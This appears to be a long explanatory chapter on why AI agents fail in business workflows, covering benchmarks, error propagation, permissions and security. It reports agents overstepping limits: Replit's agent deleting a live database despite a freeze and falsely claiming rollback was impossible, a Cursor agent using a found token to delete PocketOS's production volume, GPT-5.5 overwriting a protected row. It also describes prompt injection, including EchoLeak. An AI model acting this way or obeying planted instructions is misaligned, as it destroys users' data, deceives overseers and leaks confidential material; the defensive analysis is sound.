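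Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, studied the faults that arise because a screen keeps changing while the agent thinks. They distinguish four cases: the agent may miss a change completely, rely on an old view when a newer one is available, choose an action that becomes wrong before it takes effect, or act too late. In one task, the agent had to click on a moving balloon. When the balloon moved at higher speeds, the agent always missed if it aimed at the balloon's original position. When the software updated the target position just before the click, the agent always succeeded, although the model took the same time to respond.

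An agent acting on an outdated view of the screen has the wrong facts, so this counts as a perception error. But if the balloon moves after the agent has committed to a click, the agent has neither misread the screen nor reasoned badly. Checking the screen immediately before clicking might help, but a better model wouldn't necessarily.

Chen and Wang designed their five small tasks to expose timing faults and used them to test their own control software. Most accounting screens stay still for longer than the balloon in these tasks, but a banner can push a button down the page, and a login code can expire while the agent is typing it.

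### Full and partial completion on OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, describes a much broader test of agents that operate computers. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. In the task closest to the supplier invoice, the agent fills in an expense claim on an old reimbursement website. It must follow a written guide, take amounts from messy receipts, compare them with bank records and respond to an email that arrives halfway through.

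When OSWorld 2.0 came out in June, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. It had scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks are far shorter. According to Epoch AI, an agent fully completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, while the partial score averages the share of checkpoints it passes. If an agent gets the supplier, order number, date, currency and tax right but enters the total as 1,380 instead of 1,830, it passes five of six equally weighted checkpoints, or 83%, but the supplier would be underpaid.

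OpenAI later reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task. According to Steel's leaderboard, this is a partial score, so it should be compared with 54.8% rather than 20.6%. The comparison is still rough, because OpenAI used an August version of the test, left out the tasks that need an internet connection and simulated the delays.

Newer figures for full completion do exist:

| System | Full completion | Partial score | Who reported it |
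|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab and collaborators |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular, which helped create the test |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

The developers of the two newer systems reported their own results, and Anthropic's changes make its 41.7% hard to compare with the others. Agents have probably improved since June, but these figures don't show by how much. Both newer systems still failed to complete more than half of the tasks.

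Misread screens explain only part of the low scores. The XLANG researchers found that agents could usually click and type well. They more often failed because they forgot requirements, guessed when they should have asked the user, or submitted work without checking it. In a purchasing task, a chat message changed the rules while an agent was reading another request. The agent had read everything in front of it correctly, but it carried on under the old rules.

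Perception matters more in some tasks that people find easy. Of the tasks that a skilled person can finish in under 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. The researchers cite tasks such as closing a pop-up window that moves around the screen, which a person does without thinking.

### Why clicks are harder to control than tool calls

A tool call for a payment has named fields, such as supplier, amount and date. Ordinary software can check these fields before the payment is made and reject an amount that differs from the purchase order. A click specifies only a position on the screen, and clicking the same position may open a help page or approve a payment, depending on what the screen shows. To block the wrong click, the control software would have to interpret the screenshot, which it could misread just as the agent can.

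Restrictions are also cruder for an agent that works through screens, because it can do anything its user account allows, including things its task never requires. An auditor can search a log of tool calls for every change to a bank account number, but with a log of clicks, they have to match positions to screenshots to work out what each click did.

Even a complete screen recording can miss important actions, because many of these agents can also run code. In about a third of 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in *OSWorld 2.0*, the agent bypassed the visible interface. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the file behind a spreadsheet directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new purchases below it.

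Firms accept these drawbacks mainly because much of their older software has no connector, and building one may cost more than the work is worth. As a compromise, engineers can write a fixed script that enters an invoice through the old screens, and give the agent a tool with named fields that runs the script. The script will break when the layout changes, but the agent no longer chooses where to click.

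### Mishearing callers

A voice agent can interrupt a caller by misjudging when they have finished speaking, mishear an account number, or respond to sounds that aren't meant for it, such as a remark to someone else in the room. In the recruitment trial, a person reviewed the interviews before making a decision, but a customer-service agent may change an account while the caller is still on the line.

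*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, with a program playing the customers in synthetic speech. Most of the researchers work at Sierra, which sells AI agents and developed τ-bench. The voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text.

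The gap may reflect reasoning time as well as mishearing, because GPT-5 could reason before it answered, while a voice agent has to reply almost immediately. GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason in this way, completed only 54% of the tasks in text, just above the best voice agent in clear audio. Two reviewers also examined 43 failed conversations on tasks that text models had passed, and attributed 13 of the failures to the agent's logic and 10 to its transcription. When an agent fails a task that a different model completes from typed text, the cause is therefore not necessarily a perception error.

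Mishearing did the most damage at the start of calls, when the agent had to confirm the customer's identity. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when customers spelled them out, and then could not access the account. In retail tasks, accents reduced xAI's completion rate from 48% to 30%, but Google's only from 45% to 44%. The accents were synthetic, so the effect on real callers could be larger or smaller.

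In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test from September, voice agents completed 38.7% of calls with clean audio and 41.4% with street noise. The rate fell to 27.4% with café chatter and 8.6% with a television on. Traffic is easy to tell from a caller, but a television produces clear sentences, and some agents mistook these for the customer's speech and answered them.

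## How one mistake spreads through a workflow

Error propagation happens when later steps in a workflow use an earlier mistake as if it were correct. For example, if a voice agent mishears one digit of an account number and saves it, the next agent to open the record can read the saved number correctly and still act on the wrong number. Each later step may work as designed, so a firm that tests the steps one at a time may find nothing wrong with them.

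Several wrong results can have other explanations. An agent may make separate mistakes, such as misreading the total on one invoice and the date on another. One cause may also make several agents fail in the same way. If two agents use the same model, both may read a smudged 8 as a 3 without seeing each other's work.

To test whether an early mistake spread, a firm can correct the earliest wrong value and run the later steps again. If it did spread, the later results should now be right. If they are still wrong, the firm can try a clearer scan or a different model. Either change may fix several results at once if they had a common cause, but not if the mistakes were separate.

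The patterns are harder to tell apart when agents read each other's answers. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents tend to settle on the same early error, and that larger models correct each other less because their explanations are more persuasive. If five agents agree on a wrong account number, they may all have misread the scan, or four may have deferred to the fifth. Running them again without access to each other's answers would help show which happened.

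### Twenty steps at 99%

A common argument concludes that long workflows are bound to be unreliable. It has four premises:

- Each step succeeds with the same probability, p.
- The steps are independent, so success at one doesn't change the odds at the next.
- Nobody repairs a mistake, including the agent.
- The job succeeds only if every step does.

If each step in a workflow succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, all the steps succeed 82% of the time in a 20-step workflow and 37% in a 100-step workflow.

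Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's tests of agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software and research. He measured each task by the time a person would need, and assumed that the agent's risk of failure was the same in every minute of that time. Under this assumption, an agent has a half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to keep to tasks about one seventieth as long as its half-life, or about four minutes for an agent with a half-life of five hours.

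A constant risk of failure fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own curve. Ord took this as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He has since changed his mind, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk probably falls during a task.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates for tasks of different lengths cannot establish this either. For example, if one invoice scan in ten is nearly illegible, most of those invoices will fail early, and the invoices still in progress at step 15 will mostly be easy ones. The failure rate then falls from step to step even though no invoice has become less likely to fail.

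Repeated attempts at the same task provide better evidence. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of cases in METR's data, an agent's attempts at a task all had the same result. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Failures therefore cluster in particular tasks. Zhao's own analysis suggests that for five leading models in METR's older data, the risk of failure may not fall at all as a task proceeds. However, that analysis depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, and the results from METR's newer data are mixed. A firm that processes invoices should look for bad scans if some invoices are simply harder, and watch the late steps if the risk rises during the work.

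### When the formula is too gloomy

When errors cluster in certain tasks, pⁿ underestimates how often an agent completes the whole workflow. For example, an agent might succeed at 99.9% of steps on nine invoices in ten and at 90.9% of steps on the tenth, which is badly scanned. Its average is 99% a step, so pⁿ gives an 82% chance of completing all 20 steps, but the agent completes them on about 90% of invoices.

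Agents also repair some of their own mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) examined failed attempts and found that models had become much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating it, but still struggled without clear feedback. This limits how much self-correction can help in accounts work, where a false bank account number may produce no error message.

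Checks by other software or by people can make an even larger difference. If they catch and fix 90% of mistakes before the next step, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and all 20 steps succeed 98% of the time.

| Share of mistakes caught and repaired | 20 steps all correct | 100 steps all correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 37% |
| 50% | 90% | 61% |
| 90% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 99% |

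These figures assume that a check is equally good at catching every mistake. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a mathematical preprint on checking, makes a similar assumption and also requires the mistakes to be independent. Real checks catch some kinds of mistakes better than others. A comparison with the purchase order may catch every wrong total but no wrong account numbers, and running it twice would catch nothing more.

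Checks also stop correct work. A check that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps would interrupt about a third of 20-step runs. If staff get used to dismissing false alarms, they may dismiss real ones too.

### When it is too hopeful

The value of p often comes from tests in which each step starts with correct and complete information. In a live workflow, a step starts with whatever the previous one produced. If vague or incomplete inputs reduce each step's success rate from 99% to 97%, a 20-step workflow succeeds only 54% of the time.

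People may also forget to count the handovers between steps. A workflow with 20 steps has 19 handovers, and an agent can lose an order number or a condition at any of them. If each step and each handover succeeds 99% of the time, there are 39 chances to fail, and the whole workflow succeeds 68% of the time.

The formula also does not measure harm. It counts a typing error in a draft that nobody uses the same as a wrong account number that the firm uses for every payment to a supplier. A firm could halve its failure rate and still lose more money if the remaining mistakes were in records that many later steps use.

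### From one supplier record to the accounts

The new bank details on the scanned pump invoice may be false. If the agent saves them anyway, the mistake can spread for weeks:

| Later event | What the step takes as fact | Does correcting the supplier record fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent schedules this and other payments to the supplier | The account number on file | Only if the system looks up the number again before paying |
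| The bank sends the money | The number in the payment instruction | No, the firm has to ask the bank to recover it |
| The accounts show the invoices as paid | The bank's confirmation | No, someone has to reopen them |
| The supplier asks for its money, and an agent replies that it has already been paid | The "paid" status in the accounts | No, someone has to write again |
| A genuine invoice arrives with the supplier's real account number, and an agent flags it as suspicious | The account number on file | For future invoices, but someone has to release this one |

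The last row shows how an error can make a safeguard work against the firm. The agent compares new invoices with the supplier record to detect fraud. Once the record contains the fraudster's number, the fraudster's next invoice passes this check and the real supplier's fails.

If a chatbot gives a clerk a wrong account number for a supplier, the mistake goes no further unless the clerk copies it into the supplier record. The next employee who asks the chatbot about the supplier will get a new answer. But once the wrong number is in the record, every program that reads the record will get it.

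The clerk also knows that the answer came from a chatbot. An agent that finds the number in the accounts may be unable to distinguish it from one an employee confirmed by phone, unless the system stores each number's history and shows it to the agent.

Correcting the supplier record changes only what later steps will read. It doesn't correct copies of the false number in payment instructions or reports, recover money already sent, or change decisions already made. To repair the rest, the firm needs a list of everything that used the false number. An ordinary log of changes to the supplier record isn't enough, because it records when the number changed but not which payments, replies and forecasts relied on it.

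### Damage to documents during long edits

The same thing can happen inside a single file. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields of work.

The test used pairs of edits that cancel each other out. In one example, the model splits a non-profit organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so software can measure the damage without a separate answer key. The model carries out ten of these pairs, or 20 edits, each starting from the result of the previous edit.

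The three strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average by the end. The average across all 19 models was 50%. Most models preserved Python code well but did worse with everyday text and specialised formats.

Most pairs of edits did little harm, and a few large failures, each a drop of at least ten percentage points, accounted for about 80% of the loss. Claude Opus 4.6 had such a failure in 13.7% of runs during the first pair of edits. If every pair had carried the same, independent risk, 77% of runs would have had at least one large failure by the end. The actual figure was lower, at 49.7%, probably because some documents are much harder than others.

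The strongest models' errors were mainly alterations, whereas weaker models more often deleted content. Alterations can be harder to notice. An accountant can find a missing ledger entry by counting the entries, but counting won't reveal that a model changed $85 to $58. Later edits will sort, convert or add up the $58 as if it were correct. The scores don't separate these inherited errors from new ones, so they show how damage accumulates but not how much of it came from earlier errors.

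Short tests poorly predicted the results of long ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both preserved about 91% of the content after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT-5 had preserved 48% and Kimi K2.5 had preserved 64%. Longer documents and irrelevant files also did more harm as the edits continued.

Nobody checked the files between edits, and a firm that checked them could expect better results. Laban and colleagues gave four of the models tools for reading and writing files and running code, but with them the models lost another six percentage points on average. The tools were basic, and a better system might help. The models have improved quickly. GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content, and a version of GPT-5.4 from 16 months later preserved 71.5%.

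### When agents hand work to one another

Firms often divide work between several agents, for example one for customer service, one for IT and one for approvals. Each agent then depends on the information the others pass on. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with EntCollabBench, a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments. Each agent can use only its own department's main systems, such as personnel records, and shared tools like email. The 300 tasks require the agents to work out who should do what, pass on the necessary information and update the right records.

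The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the tasks. On 40 longer tasks made up of linked subtasks, it passed 78.33% of the subtasks but completed only 50% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 69.17% of the subtasks and also completed 50% of the tasks.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because errors accumulate as agents delegate work. The gap alone is weak evidence for this. If three subtasks each had a 78% chance of success and errors did not spread between them, all three would succeed about 47% of the time. The test also counts every subtask after a failed one as failed, even if the error would not have affected it.

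The same rule shows where the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, went wrong. The percentages fit 120 subtasks, three per task, of which it passed 94. Sixty of those passes came from the 20 tasks it completed. The other 34 came from the 20 tasks it failed, in each of which it could pass at most two subtasks. It must therefore have failed only the last subtask in at least 14 of those tasks. In the recorded runs, agents similarly failed tasks because they sent the final message from the wrong account or used the wrong format.

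Records of individual runs also give better evidence of how mistakes spread. Some agents received a request without the article or file they needed, so even a flawless agent would have failed. The agent that maintains the company's help articles did considerably better when it started a task than when it received work from others. In another common failure, an agent searched for an existing record using the wrong identifier, found nothing and created a new record. Later steps could then use the wrong record.

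*EntCollabBench* is a simulation, and three language models judged each agent's part by majority vote. But these failures could easily occur in the invoice example. If an agent searched for the pump supplier by an old name, it might create a second supplier record with the new bank details and leave the existing one unchanged. A safeguard that only checks for changes to existing bank details would miss the new record.

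Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined a wider range of failures, mostly in programming and mathematics. They classified the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of seven systems into 14 types. About 44% of the failures were in system design, such as agents not following the task's requirements or failing to stop when they should. Another 32% were in coordination between agents, and 24% were in checking the work.

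In one run, an agent read in the documentation that the username for a phone app was a phone number. The supervising agent had told it to log in with an email address, but it didn't report the correct format and the supervisor didn't ask, so the logins kept failing. A better model might have passed on the information, but a form with a required field for the username format might also have prevented the failure. In another system, Cemri and colleagues raised the success rate by 9.4% just by giving the agent in charge the final say.

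The models they tested are now old, and the categories don't show how many failures began with an error that one agent passed to another. *AgentAsk* (2025) reviewed 824 logs message by message and concluded that errors spreading along a chain are a fundamental cause of failure. Logs can show that one error followed another, but it's harder to tell from them whether the second would have happened anyway.

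Planting an error avoids this problem. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) put a false statement into the first agent's instructions and measured how many agents adopted it. When the agents worked in a chain, the statement spread from one to the next. This is good evidence that errors can spread, but it probably overstates how easily ordinary mistakes do, because models learn to treat their instructions as authoritative.

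### Who checks whom

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared a single agent with four ways of organising several agents. They ran 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement, and gave each arrangement the same tools and total computing budget.

| Arrangement | Who checks the work | Tasks completed | Error amplification | Average turns |
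|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No other agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent agents | Nobody; the system joins their answers together | 37.0% | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Agents that debate | The agents check each other | 47.7% | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Central coordinator | The coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Coordinator and debate | Both | 45.2% | 5.1 | 44.3 |

The amplification factor of 17.2 for independent agents is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not of the increase in failed tasks. Independent agents failed 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for the single agent, or about 1.2 times as many. When Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the arrangements, the amplification factor alone did not significantly predict success.

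Their results still support checking, within limits. Systems in which agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while independent agents made slightly more. But this did not lead to many more completed tasks. The system with a coordinator needed almost four times as many turns as the single agent, so checking left less of the fixed budget for the work itself. A firm willing to pay for both the checking and the work might get a better result.

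The type of work mattered more than how the agents were arranged. A coordinator improved performance by 80.8% on financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at the same time. It reduced performance by 50.3% on a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, and made almost no difference on common office tasks. Processing a single invoice also consists mostly of dependent steps, so splitting it between agents may add handovers without much benefit.

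### Checking, staging and reversing changes

Validation means checking one step's output before another step uses it. It is most valuable just before a mistake can reach many places, so a firm with limited staff should give checking changes to supplier records priority over checking every reminder email. The check also needs information that the mistake hasn't affected, such as the supplier's previous bank details.

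Several agents can also do the same step and accept the majority's answer, as *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) recommends. If three agents each have a 1% chance of error and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The benefit may be much smaller if the agents use the same model because, as with repeated readings of one scan, their errors may not be independent.

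A later step can also assume that work is sound just because an earlier step has handled it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents produced a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. An agent should therefore pass on its evidence along with its answer, and the next step should reject any answer that comes without evidence.

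Even good checks at every step can miss problems that arise between steps. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that a system can fail while each of its parts works as designed. One agent might correctly split a large invoice into two instalments, and another might correctly approve each because it falls below the limit for extra review. Only a check on the job's total would find that the payment had avoided extra review.

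Staging means saving a change where people and software can inspect it before it takes effect. The agent could save the new bank details as "pending", leave the old ones in use and hold payments to that supplier until someone confirms the change. If the details are false, staff can delete them without repairing anything else. The unposted invoices in Microsoft's accounting product work similarly.

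But staging only works if other steps cannot use the pending value. If a second agent reads the draft and tells the supplier that its details have been updated, the mistake has already spread. Staging also causes delays, during which circumstances can change. If an agent prepares a payment on Monday and someone releases it on Thursday, a colleague may have paid the invoice manually in between. The system therefore needs to repeat its checks when the change takes effect.

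Reversal deals with mistakes that get through. Staff should first pause new payments, or the false account number may spread further while they work. If the accounting system keeps the old value of every field, they can then restore the supplier's correct number in seconds. They also need to trace and correct each result that depended on the false number, which is much easier if every payment and message links to the version of the record it used.

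It can also be difficult to find the step where correction should start. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people with software backgrounds looked for the earliest point in failed runs at which someone could have intervened. All three chose the same point in 73.88% of cases, and at least two did in 95.90%. They had complete logs and training examples, which staff dealing with a missing payment may not have. If a firm corrects only a later step, the original error will remain in the system and can spread again.

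Restoring everything from last night's backup avoids the search for each error, but it erases the correct work that other people and agents have done since. Some changes can't be undone, so the firm can only reduce the harm, such as by asking for a payment back or sending a correction.

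## Permissions and hostile instructions

A firm can prevent false changes to supplier records by limiting what its agent can access, and prevention is usually cheaper than repairing the damage. These limits also determine how much a fraudster can gain by planting instructions where the agent will read them.

People often say that an agent "can" do something without saying which of four things they mean. Identity is which program is acting. Authorisation is what the firm has decided that program may do. Delegated authority is the power the program uses on behalf of someone else, such as the clerk who asked for the work. Technical ability is which of the program's requests the connected systems will carry out.

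In the invoice example, the agent's identity might be "payables-agent", its account name in the accounting system. The firm's policy authorises it to enter invoices but not to release payments. Today it is working for a clerk who handles only pump suppliers, so its delegated authority covers only those suppliers' records. But if the login the engineers gave it also works for payments, the agent has the technical ability to release one despite the policy.

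Technical ability in this sense depends on the systems around the model, not on how clever it is. Any model needs some form of access to delete a whole database, and even a weak one can do it with an administrator's password.

A program often identifies itself with a token, a long string of characters that it sends with each request. Many tokens work for anyone who has them, so the accounting system can check the string but cannot determine whether the agent, a different program or a thief sent it.

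### Three ways to give an agent access

Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. A firm can limit which records an agent reaches, what it does with them, how much money it handles and how long the access lasts. Read-only access only partly satisfies the rule, because an agent that can read every supplier contract can still leak one.

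Three common arrangements follow the rule to very different degrees:

| | Employee's own access | Shared service account | Short-lived access for one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Everything the employee can | Everything any of its users might need | The records and actions for one job |
| Whose name the log shows | Often only the employee's | Often only the account's | The agent, the job and the person who asked, if the token includes them |
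| What a thief gets with the credential | The employee's access, until someone cancels it | The widest access, possibly for months | Little, and only for minutes |
| Main drawback | Employees often have more access than the task needs | Any user may be able to borrow the account's powers | Someone has to define what each job needs |

Giving an agent the employee's own access prevents a clerk from using it to open payroll records she is not allowed to see. However, when a finance director asks for a summary of one invoice, the agent gets all of the director's access, which is more than the task needs.

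A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. When many employees share an agent with one such account, the account must have every permission that any of them might need. An accounting system, for example, can identify the account but not the employee behind a request, so it cannot refuse the request on the grounds that the employee is too junior. The agent's software has to check each user's rights, and a fault in that check can expose everything the account can access.

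Short-lived access comes closest to least privilege. For the pump invoice, a separate program could issue a ten-minute token that lets the agent read one purchase order and add one draft invoice. This suits a fixed workflow, because engineers know in advance what each step needs. An open-ended agent may find halfway through that it also needs an old credit note and have to request more access. If the program grants every such request automatically, the limits do little to restrict the agent.

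In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of the deployed agents retrieve confidential data. Yet the teams interviewed prioritized correctness over security, which they mostly left to the general restrictions described earlier.

### Reading email, editing records and paying

If a single agent reads the mailbox, edits supplier records and releases payments, a fraudster has to deceive only that agent, with one convincing email, to change the account number and collect the money. Accounts departments have long divided such jobs between people for the same reason. An employee who can both set up a supplier and pay it can steal from the firm, or lose a payment through one honest mistake.

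A firm can divide the agent's work in a similar way. The agent that reads email produces a draft with the supplier, amount, order number and any new bank details, but cannot change a supplier record. A different program manages those records and accepts a new account number only after a clerk has called the supplier on the phone number already on file. The payment program has no access to the email and pays approved invoices, up to a limit, to the confirmed account. The fraudster's email would produce a draft containing a false account number, which would have no further effect unless the clerk confirmed it.

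The division fails if the programs share a token, because each can then do whatever the others can. It also fails if the program that manages supplier records accepts the email agent's statement that a clerk has called, instead of requiring the clerk to confirm the call through their own login.

Yu and colleagues added a second layer to the limits on each agent's tools in EntCollabBench, the simulated company with 11 agents. The company's systems reject any call without a valid identity token, so a call to another department's tool would fail even if an agent managed to produce one. The three approval agents, for finance, legal and procurement, can only read documents and issue decisions. The other eight all have email and a shared drive, so the separation limits what they can change more than what information they can share.

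Dividing the work may also mean that less of it gets finished. The best model made the right decision in 80% of single-stage approvals, but no model completed more than 40% of the 20 multi-stage ones. No single agent attempted the same tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from dividing the work. The extra work is easier to estimate for supplier records. Most suppliers rarely change banks, so a phone call for each change would take very little of a clerk's time.

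### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 a programming agent from Replit deleted the live database behind an app for SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Replit's product lets people build software by describing what they want, and SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been working with the agent for nine days. SaaStr says it lost 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

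The agent could reach the live data because the app used one database for both development and real use, which SaaStr had not realised. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, repeated the instruction in capitals eleven times. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, produced a message saying it had run unauthorised commands and panicked when its queries came back empty. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is more generated text, so it doesn't establish why the agent deleted the data.

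The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the deleted data anyway. Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, according to The Stack. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject. The agent's false statement could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have stopped trying to recover the data.

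The best-documented similar case of 2026 occurred on 24 April, when an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, have published accounts. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it met a problem with a login. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the Railway storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds.

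PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says nothing warned him that it could also delete storage. The agent's instructions included a rule against destructive commands in Git, the software programmers use to track versions, unless the user asked for them. The agent made the deletion through Railway, not Git, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover it. Crane treats the deletion as a violation, and the intention behind the rule was clear enough. But whoever writes such a rule has to anticipate how an agent might do damage.

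The volume's backups were deleted with it, and Crane had to restore a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms for bookings that were no longer in the system. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the whole database, according to Abdelwahab's account for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware also reports that PocketOS got its data back. Crane did not know when he wrote his post that Railway keeps additional backups at another site for disasters.

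Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be restricted by action, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that PocketOS had a token for its entire account and that narrower ones existed for a single workspace or project, but that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Both sides have a stake, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway wants customers to connect agents to its platform.

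The two accounts are partly compatible. Railway's narrower tokens are limited in where they work, and Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for third-party apps. A token for the right project might therefore still have allowed the database to be deleted, even though PocketOS needed the token only for domains.

### Told not to act, and unable to act

Lemkin told his agent eleven times not to make changes, and Crane's had a rule against destructive commands, but both agents were still able to delete live data. An instruction is only part of the text the model processes. The model usually follows it, but nothing forces it to, however often the instruction is repeated. With a permission, another program checks the request and can refuse it whatever the model has written.

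According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can no longer modify the production database and can read live data only through a read-only copy. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database can still reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval. A user who overlooks a question about a renamed table can still lose the table's contents. But the agent now needs a person's approval to affect live data, which is a large improvement on relying on written instructions.

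Replit's restriction applies to the database that Replit manages. An app can also store a connection to an outside database, and the permissions on that connection determine what the agent can do there. PocketOS had a similar weakness. Its agent was supposed to be working in a test environment, but a token in a file gave it access to production.

An agent that can read files and run commands can use any password or token it finds in those files, so its access may extend beyond the tools the firm provides. To find out what the agent can't do, the firm needs to list these credentials and check what each one allows. It also needs to remove those the work doesn't require.

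Technical restrictions can also fail. Cursor offers a Plan Mode that is supposed to limit an agent to reading until the user approves its plan. Crane recounts that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in this mode after an agent deleted files even though the user had told it not to run anything. A restriction in the system that holds the data is safer because it still works when the agent's software has a fault.

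Crane wants hosting companies to require confirmation of destructive operations that an agent cannot complete itself. He suggests having the user type the name of the volume, but an agent can do that too. He also suggests confirmation by email, which would not stop an invoice agent that reads the mailbox. The request has to go somewhere the agent has no access, such as a manager's phone.

Railway's remedy is to wait 48 hours before deleting a volume, so that the deletion can be cancelled, whether a person requests it through the website or another program does. Previously, the delay applied only to website deletions, and those by other programs took effect immediately. The delay protects against careless employees as well as agents, and doesn't depend on judging whether a deletion is sensible, but it means keeping unwanted data for another two days. It would not help with a leak, because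 a firm cannot recall data that someone else has copied.

Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and has the user choose the projects. This would have been much safer than a permanent token in a file. But he goes too far in claiming that a predefined set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", because an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong service.

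### Instructions in emails and documents

Nobody meant to cause harm in either deletion. An outsider who does mean to cause harm can use prompt injection, which is text or other content that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. The model receives the firm's instructions, the clerk's request and the supplier's email together. Developers train models to give the firm's instructions more weight, which makes a model less likely to follow instructions in the email but doesn't rule it out.

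Prompt injection differs from ordinary fraud, although a criminal may use both. A false account number on the scanned pump invoice is ordinary fraud, and a clerk could fall for it too. Adding an instruction for the agent to mark the new details as confirmed makes the invoice a prompt injection as well. A model that ignored every planted instruction could still copy the false number into the draft.

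Security specialists knew of a related problem long before language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described the "confused deputy", a program that misuses its authority at the request of someone who lacks that authority. His example was a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into software the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to the folder containing the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the computer checked only the compiler's permissions.

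An agent with a shared service account can be a confused deputy even without prompt injection. If an employee who is not allowed to see salaries asks the agent for a colleague's salary, the personnel system returns it because the account has access. The remedy here is to check the rights of the person asking as well as those of the agent. The same principle applies to an email from a stranger, who has no authority to change a supplier record. It is harder to enforce for emails because the agent may act on any combination of a clerk's request, two emails and a contract, and the accounting system receives only the resulting tool call.

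### EchoLeak

The security company Aim Security found a serious example of prompt injection, which it named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and other Microsoft programs. An attacker only had to send an email with hidden instructions. According to Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025), Copilot could later read the email, follow the instructions, collect confidential material from the user's files and expose it to the attacker, without the user clicking on anything. Copilot also hid where the instructions had come from, which would have made the attack hard for the user to trace.

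Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw and no customers were affected. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that such an attack was possible, but not that criminals had used it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, supports Aim's view that the flaw was severe, giving it a critical score of 9.3 out of 10.

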